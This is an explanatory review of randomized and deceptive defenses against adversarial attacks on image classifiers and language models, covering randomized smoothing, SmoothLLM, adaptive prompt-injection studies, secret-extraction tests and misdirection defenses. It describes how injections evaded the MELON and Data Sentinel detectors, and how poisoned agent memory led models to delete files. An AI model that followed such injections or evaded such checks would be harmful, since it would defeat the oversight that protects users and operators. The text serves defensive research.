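Researchers had earlier tried randomizing image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows. An attacker can often make a classifier give the wrong label by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. An attacker with a copy of the classifier finds such a change by calculating the classifier's gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the result, and using it to adjust the pixels in many small steps. A randomized classifier produces a different gradient on each run, so a step that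 helps on one run may not help on the next.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got around randomization by averaging the gradient over many random runs. Their attacker looked for a change to the input that worked on average, instead of trying to predict the next random choice. They assumed the attacker knew the classifier and how it made its random choices, but not which choice would come up.

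One defense that Athalye and colleagues attacked enlarged each picture by a random amount and put it at a random position in a slightly larger blank frame. This gave about 12,500 combinations, or nearly 14 bits of entropy. In the developers' strongest test of the defense, the classifier still labeled 32.8 percent of pictures correctly. The developers had dismissed an attack on a wider range of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the changed picture fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

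Another defense switched off random parts of the classifier's neural network. Its developers had tested it only against single-step attacks. When Athalye and colleagues used many steps and averaged ten gradients at each one, accuracy also fell to zero. Under the stricter ten-out-of-ten rule, accuracy was below 10 percent.

Fourteen bits of entropy gave so little protection because the attacker did not have to guess them. One small change to an image can work for nearly every random choice, whereas a given address under ASLR is right in very few of the possible layouts. Some injections likewise work whatever random marker surrounds them.

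### Letting the defender take the average

A defender can also use averaging. In randomized smoothing, the software adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the picture, the change has little effect on which label is most common.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change the method can withstand. If the most common label has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, no change smaller than R can alter the result:

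R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) - Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, 90 percent becomes 1.28 and 10 percent becomes -1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the two labels have those probabilities, R is 0.64.

A small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The proof uses this overlap to show that the classifier must still give most copies the same label as before. In this example, a change of size 0.3 could lower the leading label's share from 90 percent to no less than 75 percent. Bringing it down to 50 percent would take a change of at least 0.64.

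The table gives results for ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures in 1,000 categories. A change of size 1 could alter 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels each, out of 255.

| Size of change | Correct, with a guarantee up to this size | Correct with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 12% | 44% |

Like the N-variant systems of Cox and colleagues, the method does not need a secret, and its guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the classifier and the strength of the noise. With enough copies, the most common label hardly depends on the particular noise, so an attacker gains very little by retrying. There is still a small chance of error because the software estimates the probabilities from a limited number of copies.

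However, the guarantee covers only changes smaller than R, so it does not cover an attacker who makes a larger change or substitutes a different picture. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

### From pixels to prompts

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted smoothing to language models. Some jailbreaks add a string of apparently meaningless characters, found by automated search, to a harmful request. Robey and colleagues discovered that these strings are fragile. Changing 10 percent of a string's characters could reduce the attack success rate to below 1 percent. Their defense works as follows:

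1. Make several copies of the prompt and change a fixed percentage of the characters in each at random.
2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Check whether more than half of the answers are harmful.
4. Return a random answer from the majority, whether harmful or harmless.

The table shows how the vote affects the chance of a harmless result, assuming that the copies are independent.

| Chance that one altered copy gets a harmless answer | 1 copy | 5 copies | 11 copies |
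|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 8% |

Voting strengthens the defense if most altered copies get harmless answers, and weakens it if most get harmful ones. Even when most answers are harmless, an attack still gets through about 1.2 percent of the time with 11 copies, so an attacker with 100 independent tries would have a 69 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The defender would need more copies to withstand that many tries.

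Robey and colleagues also derived a guarantee, but it assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the added string have changed. This is plausible for fragile strings, but a persuasive request in ordinary language is still readable with a few typos. One of the most successful injections that Dorzhiev and Liu tested against random markers was deliberately misspelled. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) offers a probabilistic certificate for SmoothLLM, but still deals with attacks that add a string to a harmful request.

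SmoothLLM greatly reduced the success of four automated jailbreak methods in its developers' tests. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) also reports that random character changes work well against meaningless strings, but describes the protection against jailbreaks in ordinary language as moderate. It argues that the protection gained does not justify the loss of performance on harmless prompts, and explores random changes that preserve a prompt's meaning.

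These tests covered jailbreaks. Agents would be harder to protect this way because they would have to run each step several times before acting, and a random change could corrupt an account number, a file name or a web address.

### Testing defenses against attackers who adapt

*PIPETTE* (2026) points out that researchers use "adaptive" both for attackers who know the defense and for those who refine their attack by repeatedly querying the target. The second kind may need hundreds of runs per task.

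Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attackers of both kinds. In one of their methods, a language model generates injections, software scores them, and the model then writes variations on those with the highest scores. Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. The table gives some of the results for prompt injection.

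| Defense | How it works | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
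| MELON | Compares the agent's actions in two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

More than 500 people in an online competition collectively broke every task in a subset, while the automated search broke 69 percent of the same tasks.

None of the 12 defenses relies mainly on random behavior, so the study does not measure randomization directly. But two of them depend on something hidden from the attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a hidden request to summarize the tools' output. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, MELON treats them as the result of an injection. Attackers who knew this wrote injections that told the model to behave normally when summarizing.

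The other, Data Sentinel, asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the software treats the text as an injection. Nasr and colleagues bypassed this defense every time with text that redefined the user's task but still let the detector repeat the key. The attacker didn't have to guess the secret in either case.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power. When attacking the detectors, the search also had access to each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not have. The results show that these defenses can fail, but not how much effort an attack on a particular product would take.

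Newer models can be harder to attack with few queries. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), an adaptive attack on Gemini Flash 3.6 succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries, while an existing attack tool succeeded in 2. But the models tested were less resistant to more capable attacking models, so a defense that works today may later fail against attackers using better models.

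A failed attack may also be weak evidence that a defense works. *RAISED* (2026) tried an automated attack that learns from partial success, but in most setups the attack never succeeded at all, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count these failures as evidence of robustness.

### The defense that never leaked

A fixed check outside the model gives the same result each time an attacker retries the same input. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared such a check with defenses inside the prompt. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt containing three secrets, switched off its safety filters and had a second copy try to extract the secrets. The attacker made ten attempts per round and adjusted its strategy after each round. In all, the researchers tested nine setups with more than 20,000 attacks.

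| Defense | Result |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's text with fixed rules and a model | Broken in round 39 |
| Telling the model never to reveal secrets | Broken in round 49 |
| Putting markers around the user's text | Broken in round 84 |
| Ranking instructions by priority | Broken in round 247 |
| Putting security rules at both ends of the prompt | Broken in round 277 |
| All of these together | No secret revealed in 500 rounds, but minor leaks |
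| Filtering the output | No leaks in 500 rounds |

Every defense that relied on the model eventually broke when used on its own. When those defenses were combined, only 23 of 5,000 attacks got anything out, and none revealed a secret. The output filter was ordinary software that blocked any response containing text from the secret prompt. In further tests with the filter, alone or combined with the other defenses, none of 15,000 attacks produced a leak.

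None of the nine setups was designed to be random, but the results show why short tests mislead. The attacker typically made little progress for a long time, then extracted nearly everything in a single round. The defense with rules at both ends of the prompt had leaked only a few words after 25 rounds but failed 252 rounds later, so a company that stopped testing at round 25 would have missed the failure.

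The filter's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Deep and colleagues counted a leak only if a response contained a secret, the agent's name or a passage of the prompt word for word, which is essentially what the filter blocked. A secret spelled out letter by letter could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. They acknowledge this limitation. Most of them work for a company that sells AI security testing. Their result supports using fixed checks for things software can specify exactly, but does not show that a filter can catch every way of expressing a secret.

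For agents, the equivalent is a check on actions. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules, on a small open model. Attacks succeeded 25.8 percent of the time without Progent and 4.2 percent with it. An attack designed to fool the language model that updates Progent's rules succeeded 2.6 percent of the time, but that attack may have been weak, since disguising the injection as routine also made the agent less likely to obey it. Progent also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed under attack from 45 to 27 percent, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

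### Rewarding the attacker with false successes

A defender can also make retries less useful by lying about whether an attempt worked. Automated attacks use a judge, usually another language model, to decide which attempts worked. The judge can easily detect a refusal, so blocking an attack gives the attacker reliable feedback.

In *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, Soosahabi and Namsani (2026) propose answering detected attacks with harmless text that looks like a success. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts and the defense misses 2 percent of them. If the defense blocks the other 980, the attacker sees 20 successes, all real. If it instead answers those 980 deceptively and the attacker's judge accepts 70 percent of the answers, the attacker sees 706 apparent successes, of which only 20 are real.

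An attacker who has time to verify only one of the 706 results has a 2.8 percent chance of picking a real success. Verifying five raises the chance to about 13 percent, and verifying 100 raises it to about 94 percent. Making more attempts does not help, because it adds false successes in the same proportion. The attacker is therefore limited by how many results they can verify rather than how many prompts they can send.

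Soosahabi and Namsani's software writes a cooperative opening, adds harmless text based on the shuffled words of the attacker's prompt, and ends with a question. They tested it against three automated jailbreak tools, using 50 harmful requests on each of two models.

| Attack tool | Real successes when the defense blocks | Real successes when it deceives |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | 20 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
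| PAIR | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 11 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

GPTFuzz and PAIR usually stopped early because they believed they had succeeded. GPTFuzz averaged about 7 attempts per request instead of 36.

The researchers then told PAIR's judge to expect deceptive answers and made it confirm each success with repeated queries. PAIR now had 2 real successes in 50 requests, compared with 5 against blocking, a difference that could be due to chance. Of its 37 claimed successes, 35 were still false. A stricter panel of judges accepted 8 percent of deceptive answers instead of 71 percent, but also rejected 18 percent of real successes instead of 3 percent. If the defense missed 5 percent of attacks and the attacker could verify five results, the stricter panel would raise the upper limit on the attacker's chance of success from 29 to 88 percent.

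*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines deception with delay. Four cooperating agents respond to a suspected attack with slow, vague and misleading answers. On 100 prepared conversations that gradually became harmful, attacks on four older models succeeded on average 6 to 14 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 11 to 26 percent under the best competing defense for each. By the researchers' own measure, HoneyTrap also consumed about two and a half times as much of the attackers' resources. Like Apple's delays in restarting iMessage, it slows each attempt.

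Deception should work less well against prompt injection than against jailbreaks. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions may find it hard to tell whether the answer is correct, but someone who tries to make an agent send them a file can see whether it arrives. To deceive the second attacker, a defender would have to send a convincing fake file. Soosahabi and Namsani leave attacks that are easy to verify out of their analysis.

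Deceptive answers may also harm legitimate users. If the detector mistakes an honest question for an attack, the user may come away with useless information, whereas after a refusal they would at least know that something went wrong. Soosahabi and Namsani did not study this effect, and they suggest that clear refusals may still be better in chatbots.

### What unpredictable behavior costs

Random behavior makes an agent harder to test. A developer can check an input once if it always produces the same action, but if the action is random, the developer needs about 150 runs without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 2 percent, and about 3,000 for 0.1 percent. An agent that chooses among ten policies needs that many runs for each policy, because the average failure rate can be low even if one policy fails often.

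Measuring an agent's behavior is already difficult without deliberate randomization. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested whether false records in an agent's memory could make 29 hosted models delete files. In the same 14,294 trials, the average deletion rate was 1.21 percent under the scoring rule chosen in advance, 12.9 percent under a broader rule and 20.2 percent if any deletion command counted. Results also varied with the prompts, the agent's instructions and when the tests took place. Adding random policies would make it even harder to tell whether an update had made the agent safer.

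Users also expect consistency. If an agent asks for approval before one payment but not before an identical one the next day, a user cannot learn when to watch closely. Two customers who make the same request may get different treatment for no reason anyone can give them.

After an incident, investigators need to know what the agent did and why. The developer can record every random choice, and keep the record where attackers cannot read it, so that investigators can repeat the software's own choices. A hosted model may have changed by then, however. The record could show, for example, that an agent randomly skipped the approval step just before it sent a customer's money to a thief. The company would still have to justify a policy that allowed the agent to skip that step.
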